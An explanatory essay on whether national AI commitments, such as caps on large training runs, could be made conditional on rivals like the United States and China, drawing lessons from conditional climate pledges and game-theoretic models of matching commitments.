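# National AI Commitments That Depend on What Rivals Do

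## What does it mean for a country's AI commitment to depend on its rivals?

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something, or to do more, if a stated condition holds. Governments make such promises in trade talks and especially in climate policy. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) counts more than 120 countries whose climate plans depend partly on foreign money or on what other countries do. A government could do the same for artificial intelligence (AI) by accepting some limits on its developers unconditionally and offering further limits if its rivals accept them too.

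Suppose country A pledges to make every AI developer on its territory run safety tests on a new model before releasing it, whatever other countries do. It also pledges to cap its largest training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) if country B caps its own. The testing rule is the unconditional part of the pledge, and the cap is the conditional part. B's cap is the trigger, the event that brings the conditional part into effect.

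A has a reason to divide its promises this way. Tests before release protect A's public from A's own products, so they are worth having even if B does nothing. But the cap slows A's best developers, and if B's developers don't slow down too, A falls behind and somebody builds the more dangerous system anyway. A government may well refuse to adopt the cap alone, even if it would accept one that its rivals also adopted.

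### Pledge and review

A can make this promise without first negotiating a treaty with B. The usual arrangement is called pledge and review, in which each country sets its own promise, publishes it and reports on its progress. MIT's introductory guide *New to Climate Change?* uses the term for the 2015 Paris Agreement, the best-known working example. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries, but under the Paris Agreement each party writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC).

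Article 4 of the *Paris Agreement*, a treaty under the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC), requires each party to submit a plan every five years but lets it choose the size of its target. Each new plan is supposed to go further than the last, and a party may also revise its plan between rounds to raise its ambition. The convention's secretariat keeps the plans in a public registry. Parties must account for their emissions against their plans, and a periodic review of collective progress, the global stocktake, informs the next round.

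Many governments have used that freedom to split their plans into unconditional and conditional parts. In Aklin and colleagues' list, Angola promised to cut emissions by 15% by 2025 unconditionally and by a further 10% on conditions. The Democratic Republic of the Congo promised a 21% cut by 2030, of which only 2 percentage points were unconditional. Plans with similar headline figures can therefore differ greatly in how much the country has promised to do by itself. The UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) projects that the 64 countries that had filed new plans will together emit about 13.0 billion tonnes in 2035, or 12.3 billion if they also carry out every conditional element.

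Some writers want to apply this model to AI. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Palacio (2026) proposes voluntary commitments and regular updates. To make up for weak political trust, she adds testing, limits and verification borrowed from nuclear non-proliferation. Her outline includes no promises that grow when a rival acts. Pledge and review can work well without such promises, and a country can also make them outside any such system, in a speech or a statute.

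### Four kinds of condition

The invented pledge contains a participation condition, which requires named rivals to join or make a comparable effort. The European Union attached one to its 2010 offer to cut emissions by 30% instead of 20%, and Australia made a similar offer. Under such a condition, a rival decides whether A's further promise takes effect.

Suppose instead that A is a poorer country and promises the cap if richer countries pay for its inspectors and testing laboratories. This promise depends on outside help and is unaffected by B's training runs. Climate Policy's *Uncertainty about conditional NDCs heightens risks to the Paris Agreement* (2019) reports that 136 national climate plans depended on finance, technology transfer or help in building administrative capacity. Devpolicy's *Conditions (and risks) attached* warns that if rich countries fail to find the money, the conditional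 emissions cuts will not happen and the gap to the temperature goal will remain.

Climate policy can teach only a limited amount about rivals because most of its conditional promises depend on outside help. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, blame free riding under the Paris Agreement on the unconditional nature of most NDCs. This seems inconsistent with a count of 136 conditional plans, but the two works probably have different conditions in mind. Nearly all the targets that Aklin and colleagues list depend on support from abroad, and hardly any depend on a competitor cutting its own emissions, as in the kind of promise A makes to B.

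A capability condition depends on what AI systems can do. Country A would cap its training runs once any system, whether built by A's developers or B's, reached a defined level of danger, such as the ability to break into a power grid without human help. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" of this general type. Rivals can agree on such a condition without trusting each other's intentions, but they must agree on the test and on who runs it.

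Under a lead condition, A keeps its cap as long as its best systems stay ahead of B's, say by a year. B does not have to sign or promise anything, but it can end A's restraint by catching up. B can keep A's cap in force only by staying behind, so the condition is a poor offer to a rival, whatever its merits as domestic policy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on when states should be able to leave such agreements, suggests that a state's incentives on joining may also depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next state.

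These conditions can be combined. A could promise to cap its training runs if both B caps its own and systems reach the dangerous level. Requiring both makes the promise safer for A to give but less likely to take effect.

### Stepping up, stepping down and signing a treaty

A's promise steps up, because A does more once B acts. A could instead make a promise that steps down, by capping its training runs from the first day and lifting the cap if B has not followed within a year. Aklin and colleagues draw a related distinction between forward-looking reciprocity, in which states exchange offers, and backward-looking reciprocity, in which they punish defection. A treaty differs from both kinds of promise because A and B take on obligations to each other in a single text.

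| Arrangement | While B makes up its mind | If B caps | If B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-up promise | A tests | A tests and caps | A tests |
| Step-down promise | A tests and caps | A tests and caps | A tests, and lifts its cap after a year |
| Treaty on caps | A tests | Both must cap from the agreed date | No treaty; A tests |

Under every arrangement, A's final position depends only on whether B caps. The arrangements differ in what happens while A waits and in the effect of mistakes. Under the step-up promise, A gives up nothing while it waits, but B gets no proof that A is serious. Under the step-down promise, A caps first, which is better evidence of good faith but gives B a year in which to race ahead. Mistakes also matter more under the step-down promise, because a false alarm (a finding that a rival has broken its promise when it has not) can end a cap that was working. If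 A wrongly concludes under the step-up promise that B has not yet acted, A's cap merely starts late.

Neither promise puts B under any obligation. A alone wrote the pledge, interprets it and can withdraw it, subject to what its own courts and voters will tolerate. Under a treaty, A and B would each owe the other a cap, and neither would have to go first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft of such a treaty, in which the United States and China lead a coalition of states, sit on the council that governs the agreement and make their own efforts to verify compliance. The drawback of a treaty is that it has no effect until the necessary governments consent.

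The distinction between the two is less clear in practice. Treaties often take effect only after certain states ratify, which is a participation condition, and treaty law lets a party suspend its obligations after another party's serious breach, which works like a step-down promise. Conditions can also be unwritten. Aklin and colleagues describe the Paris Agreement as implicitly conditional, since a government can watch what others pledge and do before deciding how far to raise its own target. When conditions are unwritten, rivals have to guess how much restraint would prompt a response.

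### The United States and China at the end of 2026

For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, B matters most when it is the United States or China. These are the pivotal parties, meaning that an agreement cannot work without them. The draft superintelligence treaty describes their participation as the key to any AI agreement, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* predicts that other states could have a powerful incentive to sign if these two joined. A cap that left out either country would leave one of the two strongest competitors free to continue. Palacio writes that each government believes falling behind would leave it militarily, economically or politically vulnerable.

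The United States fears giving up an advantage. After a summit with President Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Donald Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and claimed a lead over China of at least a year, perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The estimate is his own, but a government that believes it will expect a unilateral cap to help China catch up. China's worry is easiest to see in the dispute over advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes new American export curbs in the days before the leaders met again in November, a Chinese threat of countermeasures, and an economist's view that China needs to stop a spiral of further controls. If China alone capped its training runs, it would add its own limit to those the United States already imposes.

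A search found no formal national AI pledge like A's, with a part that depends on a rival's conduct, but the search was too limited to show that none exists. The nearest candidates come from the US–China talks of 2026, which produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included the point. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes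 that he didn't say what they would contain or when they would take effect.

The two governments say they will do these things together. As reported, none of them specifies what either country would do alone, what it would add if the other acted, or what event would trigger that addition. Bessent said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but he was describing relations with China as a whole.

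### Two expectations

If a country did make such a pledge, reciprocity might remove the fear of acting alone. Country A need not worry about capping while country B races, because A's cap does not start until B's does, and B learns that if it caps, A will too. Heitzig and colleagues' proposal for binding climate commitments that depend on one another rests on this reasoning. *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (2018), a laboratory experiment, gives it some qualified support where the promise is credible.

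Climate policy also gives a reason for doubt. In *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (2012), the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal and his colleagues asked whether one major actor's conditional promise could induce others to do more. They estimated that a cut by any actor lowers the cost of cutting for the others, which widens the range of deals everyone could accept, but that the saving seemed too small to produce significant unilateral changes in policy. The effect could be larger in AI, because much of what A loses by capping alone is its position relative to B, and that loss shrinks if B caps too. How much it shrinks depends on whether A can confirm B's cap, and on whether A fears B more than it wants the larger system for its own sake.

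The opposing expectation is that conditions give control to whichever major power least wants restraint. Underdal called the general version the law of the least ambitious program, which holds that an agreement needing everyone's consent goes no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. Under A's pledge, B can prevent A's cap by doing nothing. If B makes the same pledge in return, both countries keep their word whether both cap or neither does.

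On this view, the greater harm may come earlier, when A drafts the pledge. Suppose A would have capped its training runs anyway, for its own safety. Once conditional promises become respectable, A can move the cap from the unconditional part of its pledge to the conditional part, and so look more ambitious while doing less. Deciding between the two expectations therefore requires checking whether conditional parts ever come into effect and estimating what each country would have done if it had never attached a condition.

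## Did the conditional parts of climate pledges ever take effect?

The parts of climate pledges that depended on what other countries did almost never took effect. Around the time of the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen in December 2009, the European Union, Australia, Norway and New Zealand each offered a deeper emissions cut for 2020 if other countries did enough. None of them adopted its higher 2020 target. This does not necessarily mean that other countries did too little. The EU's emissions fell by about as much as its higher target would have required anyway, and Australia stayed at its lowest target even after its own official adviser had found that others had done enough for it to go further.

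### The EU's offer of 30%

In March 2007 the EU's heads of government, meeting as the European Council, committed the EU to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, whatever others did. They offered to raise the cut to 30% as part of a global agreement, provided that other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and that the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately, given their responsibilities and capabilities.

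The offer did not define "comparable". In January 2009 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed four indicators for dividing the effort among developed countries. These were income per head, to reflect who could afford to cut; emissions per unit of economic output, to identify who still had cheap cuts to make; the trend in emissions since 1990, to credit early action; and population growth, to give growing countries some allowance. The indicators can conflict. A rich country with a growing population, for example, would be expected to do more because of its income but less because of its population growth. EU governments never agreed on fixed weights for the indicators. For developing countries as a group, the Commission suggested emissions 15–30% below business as usual (the level expected without new policies) by 2020.

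Even after a favourable judgement, the EU would have needed new legislation to move to 30%. Under its 2009 emissions trading law, the process was to start when an international agreement was signed. The Commission would then have three months to report on what the agreement required, after which the member states and the European Parliament would have to pass the legislation. Any government that disliked the result could still fight it at that stage.

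Copenhagen produced no such agreement. A group of leaders negotiated the Copenhagen Accord, a short political text under which each country listed its own target, and the full conference only took note of it. The EU entered both of its figures in January 2010. The other main entries appear in *Global Action and Australia's Role* (2014), part of a review by the Climate Change Authority, an independent body that advises Australia's government and parliament. The United States offered a cut of around 17% from 2005 levels, and China offered to lower its emissions per unit of output by 40–45%. Because American emissions had grown between 1990 and 2005, the US target was only about 4% below 1990 levels, which was hard to call comparable with the EU's 30%, or even its 20%.

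In 2010 the EU therefore debated whether to adopt the 30% target anyway. The recession had reduced industrial output and emissions. In May the Commission estimated that the 20% target would now cost about €48 billion a year by 2020, down from the €70 billion it had expected two years before. A 30% target would cost about €81 billion, only €11 billion more than the earlier estimate governments had accepted for 20%. In July the British, French and German ministers responsible for climate policy jointly called for 30%, partly because they thought a weak target would leave Europe behind in low-carbon industries. Poland and much of heavy industry were opposed, in large part because they feared that factories would move abroad.

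Another objection was that if the EU committed to the 30% cut unconditionally, it would have nothing left to offer in later talks. This objection does not weaken as the cut gets cheaper, so a condition can still keep a government from making a cut that it might by then be willing to make for its own reasons.

The EU did not move to its 30% target, which the Climate Change Authority still listed as conditional in February 2014. The same list includes domestic targets of 40% for Germany and 34% for the United Kingdom, so two large members had set targets well above the EU's common one without waiting for countries outside Europe to act.

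The EU's present 27 members emitted about 31% less in 2020 than in 1990. The reduction was larger if the United Kingdom is included, which left in January 2020 and whose emissions had fallen faster. The EU therefore reached the 30% cut it had promised conditionally, though it never made that promise unconditional. However, the pandemic caused much of the drop in the final year. The reduction in 2019 was about 24%, enough to meet the 20% target but not the 30% one.

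Hitting 30% in one year also differs from having had a 30% target all along. A 30% target adopted in 2010 would have reduced the supply of emission permits every year after that. Instead, the EU's trading system had built up a surplus of about 2 billion permits by 2013, and permit prices stayed low for years. The condition probably prevented some emissions cuts, though less than the full difference between 20% and 30%. In October 2014, EU leaders adopted a single 2030 target of at least 40%, with no higher conditional offer.

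### Australia's written conditions

Australia stated its conditions in much more detail, which makes it the better test of whether clear drafting helps. In 2009 its Labor government promised to cut emissions 5% from 2000 levels by 2020 whatever others did, and published the terms on which it might raise the cut to 15% or 25%. The Climate Change Authority, which was legally required to review the country's targets, assessed each set of terms in February 2014. Some of the terms refer to atmospheric greenhouse gas concentrations, measured in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide or its equivalent.

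| Cut by 2020 | Main conditions | The Authority's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | Already in force |
| More than 5% | Sufficient clarity about the targets of advanced economies and the actions of China and India; credible commitments by the major emitters; clear rules on accounting and carbon markets | Satisfied |
| 15% | An agreement in which major developing economies restrain emissions substantially and advanced economies make commitments comparable to Australia's; advanced economies together 15–25% below 1990; the world on track for 510–540 ppm | Unclear |
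| 25% | Global action able to hold concentrations at 450 ppm or lower; advanced economies together at least 25% below 1990; major developing economies at least 20% below business as usual; global emissions peaking by 2020 | Not satisfied |

The Authority readily concluded that the conditions for going beyond 5% had been met. All the major emitters had put forward goals for 2020, and the 2011 climate conference in Durban had set up a framework for measuring and verifying them. The accounting rules were clear for countries with new targets under the Kyoto Protocol, and other countries were due to explain their own rules in reports starting in January 2014.

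It was much less clear whether the 15% conditions had been met. Studies generally projected that the world was heading for about 550 ppm, just outside the required range of 510–540 ppm, but the estimates were so uncertain that the Authority could not rule out that range. Estimates of the advanced economies' combined pledges ran from 12% to 18% below 1990 levels, while the condition called for at least 15%. The Authority accepted that readers could legitimately reach different conclusions. Applying the numerical thresholds still required judgement because nobody could measure these quantities to within a few points. The 25% conditions were easier to judge. Most studies did not show the 2020 pledges to be on track for 450 ppm, and the advanced economies were unlikely to reach 25% even under generous assumptions.

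The Business Council of Australia, the Australian Industry Greenhouse Network and the petroleum and cement associations disagreed, submitting that other countries had not met even the conditions for the lowest step, going beyond 5%. Their main reason was that major developing economies had not yet committed to restrain their emissions substantially, and advanced economies had not taken on commitments comparable to Australia's. The Authority disputed the facts. It also replied that the groups were applying the wrong test, since the conditions for going beyond 5% include neither requirement. The wording clearly supports the Authority on this point, because both requirements appear only in the conditions for the 15% and 25% targets.

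Australia kept its 2020 target at 5% after a new government in effect applied a stricter condition than the published one. Australia had committed to say by 30 April 2014 whether it would raise the target, and by then a conservative coalition under Tony Abbott had replaced the Labor government. Abbott had said in November 2013 that Australia would go no further than 5% without serious and binding commitments from other countries. But the published conditions for going beyond 5% did not mention the legal form of other countries' action, and the Authority called it a common misconception that they required a legally binding agreement. In its view, even the conditions for 15% and 25%, which do call for international agreement, allowed for a set of UN decisions that would not all be binding.

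Strictly speaking, Australia broke no promise by doing so. The policy stated that the government "will not increase" the target above 5% until other countries had done certain things. It did not commit Australia to raising the target once they had, and it gave no figure for the first step, which could have meant 6% or 14%. Even a pledge with precise conditions commits a government to nothing further if those conditions only define when it may do more.

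The government's adviser, the Climate Change Authority, did not treat the conditions as decisive either. Its report *Reducing Australia's Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2014) recommended a cut of at least 15%, rising to 19% with credit carried over from beating Australia's earlier Kyoto target. It did so even though its finding on the conditions had left 15% in doubt. By law the Authority also had to consider climate science, cost and fairness, and it argued that a 5% cut would leave later Australians an improbably large task. It estimated that moving to the higher target would slow annual growth in income per person by only 0.02 percentage points, provided that Australia could buy emissions cuts abroad. When what rivals have done is only one consideration among several, a government that finds the others unpersuasive can easily set the recommendation aside.

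### Norway, New Zealand and the problem of everyone waiting

Norway promised to cut emissions 30% from 1990 levels by 2020, or 40% as part of a global agreement in which the major emitters accepted cuts in line with limiting warming to 2°C. New Zealand offered 10–20% on similar conditions, which also required comparable efforts by other developed countries and workable rules on forests and carbon markets. It had no unconditional target for 2020 until August 2013, when it added one of 5%. The Climate Change Authority's list of February 2014 still showed both higher offers as conditional, and neither country adopted its higher target before 2020. Countries never reached the kind of agreement the two had specified for that period. The new climate targets that the United States and China announced jointly in November 2014 were for the years after 2020.

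Norway is one possible exception, though on a longer timescale. The Climate Change Authority noted that Norway had pledged to become carbon neutral by 2030 if an ambitious global agreement also bound other developed countries to extensive obligations. Otherwise, the target date was 2050. The Norwegian parliament voted for the 2030 target in June 2016, when it approved the Paris Agreement. The agreement very much appears to have triggered the earlier date. But parliament voted over the minority government's objections, and Norway may reach neutrality partly by paying for emissions cuts in other countries, which makes the target much easier to meet than it sounds.

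The 2020 offers also depended on one another. Australia's 15% target depended partly on the advanced economies' combined targets, which depended on whether the EU, Norway and New Zealand adopted their higher figures. Those three were waiting for commitments from other developed countries, including Australia. If all four had moved together, each would have come closer to satisfying the others' conditions, but none had a reason to go first while its own conditions were unmet. Even governments that sincerely wanted the higher targets would have faced this problem. All four were also waiting for the United States and the large developing economies, whose emissions were far greater than those of Norway or New Zealand.

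### Conditions on money under the Paris Agreement

Most conditional parts of climate plans depend on outside help rather than on what rivals do. In an early example, Indonesia pledged to cut its 2020 emissions to 26% below business as usual, and said it could reach up to 41% with international support.

The UNFCCC's *Additional information on domestic mitigation measures* (2025) covers the 64 countries that had filed new plans by September 2025. Of these, 70% listed measures aimed at wholly or partly conditional targets, up from 67% in their previous plans, and 27 countries gave both an unconditional and a conditional target. The secretariat treats a high share of conditional measures as a sign that countries need help. For example, the share of countries with conditional measures exceeded the share with purely unconditional ones by 28 percentage points for cutting deforestation by 2035,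 and by 25 points for solar energy. The conditional elements also depend on carbon markets and on how much carbon forests can absorb, according to the UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023).

These conditional parts would lower emissions by a few more percentage points. The UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025) covered the 113 countries that had filed by early November 2025. It projected that their emissions in 2035 would be 10% below the 2019 level if they carried out only the unconditional parts, and 14% below if they carried out everything. A year later the UN had plans from 154 countries, though no longer from the United States, which had left the agreement. The UN now expected global emissions to fall by 6%, or 9% with the conditional targets, according to The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026).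 Scientists estimate that holding warming near 1.5°C would require a cut of about 60%.

It is hard to establish whether countries have fulfilled the conditional parts of their pledges. Pauw and colleagues, who analysed 168 first-round plans in 2020, found that the conditions were often poorly defined and that carrying out every conditional contribution would cost more than the $100 billion a year rich countries had promised, even if all of that money went to those contributions. In the 2025 synthesis, the countries that put figures on their needs reported almost $2 trillion in total, by the UNFCCC's count. 350.org's *UN Report on Countries Climate Targets* (2025) lists about $1.07 trillion of that as wanted from international sources.

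Better reporting has not yet settled the question. Countries now file transparency reports on their progress under the Paris Agreement, and the UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) finds that 50 countries, with 58.6% of global emissions, have made initial progress towards their 2030 targets. That finding does not distinguish conditional from unconditional targets. The two are hard to separate because some countries list measures for a single option, such as solar energy, under both. If such a country builds more solar farms, it is hard to tell whether it is meeting its unconditional pledge or the one that depended on help. Total climate spending does not show whether the conditions were met either. The Straits Times reports that global climate finance rose to an average of $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, but private investment and household purchases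 such as electric vehicles drove most of the increase, and car purchases by households in rich countries do not meet any country's conditions.

### What carries over to AI

The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence about rivals. A rich country that meets a support condition spends some money, gets an emissions cut it wants, and hardly changes its standing against the country it paid. But if China met an American condition by capping its training runs, it would give up some of what the two countries are competing for. Promises that depend on outside help may well be useful in AI, but they do not affect the race between the strongest developers.

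The remaining evidence is the four offers for 2020, which are a small sample and hardly independent, since all four countries were waiting on the same negotiation. They may also make participation conditions look worse than they need to be. Australia produced about 1.3% of the world's emissions, so its extra effort was never going to have much influence on American or Chinese decisions, and its conditions depended on the combined effect of dozens of national policies on the atmosphere. An American promise to match a Chinese cap would depend on one act by one rival and would offer that rival something large in return. The United States might not be able to confirm that China had acted, but the two governments would not have to argue over whether atmospheric concentrations were heading for 540 or 550 ppm.

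Climate policy was also an easier case because the EU moved towards a 30% emissions cut even though its condition for that target was never met. Cleaner power became cheaper, and member states had their own reasons to cut emissions. There is no obvious equivalent for a cap on training runs. As AI systems become more capable, the commercial and military reward for building the next one seems more likely to grow than to shrink. If the condition in an AI pledge is not met, the restraint that depended on it probably won't happen for other reasons.

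The Australian case is the most relevant to how such a pledge should be written. A government that wants a rival to believe its offer could specify the size of the further step, who decides whether the rival has done enough, and the date by which the step follows. Australia's policy for going beyond 5% specified none of these. A later government could still read an unwritten condition into even a well-drafted policy statement. Putting the pledge into a statute would make this harder, since that government would have to persuade a legislature to change the law.

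## How can a promise to match others raise what everyone does?

A promise to match increases what a rival gets for its own effort. Suppose country A promises to add half a unit of restraint for every unit that country B undertakes. B then gets one and a half units of restraint for each unit it undertakes, which gives it a reason to do more than it would alone. If B makes the same promise to A, both countries do more and, under strong assumptions, both end up better off. The climate offers for 2020 gave other countries little incentive of this kind, because no single government could gain much by doing slightly more.

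### Free riding

A public good, such as lower emissions, benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. Restraint on AI is partly a public good too. If a cap on A's training runs reduces the chance of an accident that would harm both countries, B becomes safer without capping its own. Each country therefore has a reason to free ride, or leave the effort to others and enjoy the result.

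A small example shows how much countries can lose this way. Let x_A and x_B be the amounts of restraint that two equal countries, A and B, undertake. Each country's payoff is total restraint minus half the square of its own restraint, so A gets x_A + x_B − ½x_A². Each additional unit of restraint is a heavier burden than the last. Once A is doing x_A, a little more reduces its payoff by x_A per unit, before counting the benefit.

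Without any promises, A gains 1 from each extra unit of its own restraint and stops when the loss from another unit reaches 1. B does the same, so each does 1 unit and gets 1 + 1 − ½ = 1.5.

But each unit also benefits the other country, so it is worth 2 to the pair. Together they would do best if each continued until one more unit cost 2. Each would then do 2 units and get a net benefit of 2 + 2 − 2 = 2.

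A simple agreement to do 2 each would be fragile, because A could drop back to 1 while B kept its word. A would then get 3 − ½ = 2.5, and B would get 3 − 2 = 1.

### The matching game

Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, proposed a way to reach the joint optimum without coercion, at least for identical parties with perfect information. In the first stage of his game, each party announces a matching rate, the amount it will add for every unit that another contributes. In the second stage, the parties know these rates and choose their unconditional contributions, and the matching contributions follow automatically.

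In the example, suppose both countries have announced the matching rate m, and let a_A and a_B be the unconditional parts of their restraint. A's total restraint is then x_A = a_A + m·a_B. If A adds one unit to its unconditional part, B adds m units, so A gains 1 + m from a unit that used to bring it 1. A therefore keeps adding restraint until one more unit would cost it 1 + m, which happens when its total restraint is 1 + m. The same reasoning applies to B.

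| Matching rate | Unconditional part of each | Matching part of each | Total restraint of each | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| ½ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 − 1.125 = 1.875 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |

Full matching thus produces the joint optimum, even though each country chooses its unconditional part purely in its own interest. Under full matching, it also doesn't matter how the two countries divide the unconditional parts. A could put forward 2 and B nothing, and each would still end up doing 2. *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2006) found the same feature in a model with different payoffs. A large unconditional part in a pledge therefore does not always mean that a country will do more.

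### Why would a country offer to match?

A self-interested country may announce a high matching rate because it can obtain the same total restraint with less of its own by encouraging the other country to act. Suppose countries A and B each match at a rate of one half. A can get one unit of total restraint by doing two thirds of a unit unconditionally, which B matches with one third. If A instead induces B to do two thirds unconditionally, A has to add only one third.

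Suppose A raises its matching rate from 0.5 to 0.6 while B stays at 0.5. B now does 1.6 in total. A still does 1.5, because it reduces its unconditional part by as much as its matching part grows. A's payoff rises from 1.875 to 1.975 and B's falls to 1.82, which gives B a reason to raise its own rate. This competition ends at full matching, a rate of 1, because A would then lose by raising its rate and gain nothing by lowering it.

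*A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action* (Guttman 1982) describes matching as lowering the effective price the other party pays for the public good. It also shows that matching reaches the optimum only in a special case. In the paper's fuller model, matching rates are too low if the public good takes up a noticeable share of the parties' budgets, and the shortfall grows with the number of parties. Rates are also too low if the benefits go mainly to whoever contributes. The paper's example is a company's research programme, which may be worth a dollar to the company for every 50 cents it is worth to competitors. Safety tests on AI models resemble this case, since they mostly protect the public of the country that requires them. A cap on the most dangerous systems is closer to a pure public good, so it is a better candidate for matching.

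### When only one country can bind itself

Matching is less attractive to B if only A offers it. With A's rate at one half and B's at zero, B does 1.5 and A still does 1, because A cuts its unconditional part from 1 to 0.25. A gets 2, but B gets only 1.375, less than the 1.5 it would get without any promises. *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* contains a similar result, and *Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (2014) describes such a loss as a general danger of one-sided matching that a further commitment could avoid. In the two-country example, whether B loses depends on A's rate. The best rate for A is about 0.78, at which B gets 1.59, slightly more than it would get without promises.

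B might reasonably want a guarantee that A will not shrink its unconditional part after making the offer.

A could instead name specific amounts, as when it offers a cap in return for a cap. Suppose A promises to do 2 if B first does at least 2, and otherwise to do only 1. B's payoff is 2 if it accepts and 1.5 if it refuses, so it accepts. Only A has to bind itself, because B acts before A has to deliver.

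Boadway and colleagues call this a quantity-contingent mechanism and show that it can lead to an efficient outcome, in which neither country could gain without the other losing. The drawback is that A can set terms that give it all the gains. In the example, A's best offer is to do about 1.79 if B does at least 2.26. B then gets 1.5, the same as it would get by refusing, while A gets 2.44. If A could also commit to doing nothing after a refusal, it could demand still more.

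A major power would probably not accept such terms. Guttman objects that the recipient of a one-sided offer would do better to reply with an offer of its own, so he has both sides announce their matching rates at the same time.

### Matching between unequal countries

Molina, Akçay and colleagues (2020), in *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, modeled two countries that differ in what they gain from emitting and what they lose from climate change. Each country benefits from its own emissions at a diminishing rate and suffers damage from total emissions at an increasing rate. Each cares only about its own payoff, and they choose their matching rates first and their unconditional cuts second, with one choice at each stage.

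Molina and colleagues measure cuts from the emissions each country would choose in its own interest without an agreement. An earlier model started with at least one country emitting more than was in its own interest, so some of the improvement in that model would have happened without any matching.

The game provably leads to a single pair of emissions levels. Both countries emit less than they would without the agreement, and both are better off. The matching rates are reciprocal, so if one country matches each unit of the other's cuts with 2 units of its own, the other matches each unit with half a unit. At such rates, neither country would get more restraint per unit of its own cuts if it raised its rate further.

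The outcome is locally efficient, meaning no small change would benefit both countries, but it doesn't generally produce the largest combined payoff. Unless a further cut would cost both countries the same, the country with cheaper cuts cuts too little and the other too much.

Molina and colleagues present this as a first step and acknowledge its limits. Their model treats decades of policy as one decision, so the countries cannot watch and respond to each other. They also require that neither country raise its emissions when the other cuts, and they do not solve the case of more than two countries. With more countries, they argue, everyone would probably have to sign, because outsiders could otherwise emit more as members emitted less. The AI equivalent would be a third country that attracts developers and computing power as the United States and China hold back.

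The biggest limit on matching promises is that countries may not keep them. If only one country can abandon its matching rate before the unconditional cuts, it gains nothing, because the other can reduce its unconditional cut in response. If both can abandon their rates, the announcements become what game theorists call cheap talk, and the countries return to the emissions they would have chosen without an agreement.

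Timing also matters. In the example with full matching, A could wait until B had done its 2 and then not deliver its matching part. A would again get 2.5 and leave B with 1, as if it had broken a simple agreement to do 2 each. Molina and colleagues emphasise that their scheme needs no central enforcer and works if countries keep their word, but the temptation to break it is as strong as under the simple agreement. The advantage of matching is that countries don't have to negotiate a fixed target for each party.

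### When each side waits for the other

Conditional promises can also fail because each refers to the other, which is called the circularity problem. If A and B each pledge to adopt a cap once the other does, both can keep their word by doing nothing. If each insists on seeing the other's cap in operation first, neither can ever start. The four climate offers for 2020 had a version of this problem.

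*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of promises that no outcome can satisfy. Two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

The matching game avoids this problem because each country matches only the other's unconditional part. If A promised 1 unit plus the whole of B's total, and B promised 1 unit plus the whole of A's total, each total would have to exceed the other by 1, which is impossible. A matching pledge therefore has to state which part of the rival's effort it matches.

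Kalai and colleagues' solution is to make each promise depend on the other side's promise, rather than on the action that results from it. They illustrate this with a divorcing couple who can each hire one of two kinds of lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and is otherwise aggressive. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and a spouse who switches to a tough lawyer meets aggression in return. Neither lawyer has to wait for the other to act, because each responds to the kind of lawyer the other side has hired.

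Governments could do something similar with mirrored declarations, which are separate national statements that make the same or parallel promises without a signed joint text. Each declaration could say that the cap takes effect on a fixed date if the other government has published the same text by then. Both governments can check whether the text exists, and both caps start together. Neither government has to go first, but A starts its cap relying on B's promise, before it has seen B act on it. Drafting that better avoids circularity therefore makes the arrangement depend more on whether B's promise is binding.

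Kalai and colleagues prove a much more general result for any two-player game with a finite number of options. Suitable conditional commitments can support every feasible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. The commitments are voluntary, since either player may ignore them and play the original game. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after similar results for games that the same players repeat indefinitely.

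The theorem shows that good outcomes are possible, but not that countries will reach them. In the two-country example, promises can sustain 2 units of restraint each, but they can also sustain about 0.27 each, far less than the countries would do with no promises. The low figure holds if each country has promised to do nothing should the other depart from it. To reach the better outcome, the two sides have to choose compatible promises. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Talking beforehand makes compatible promises much more likely, even if nothing said is binding. Talks between the American and Chinese governments could therefore be useful even if they produced only an agreed wording.

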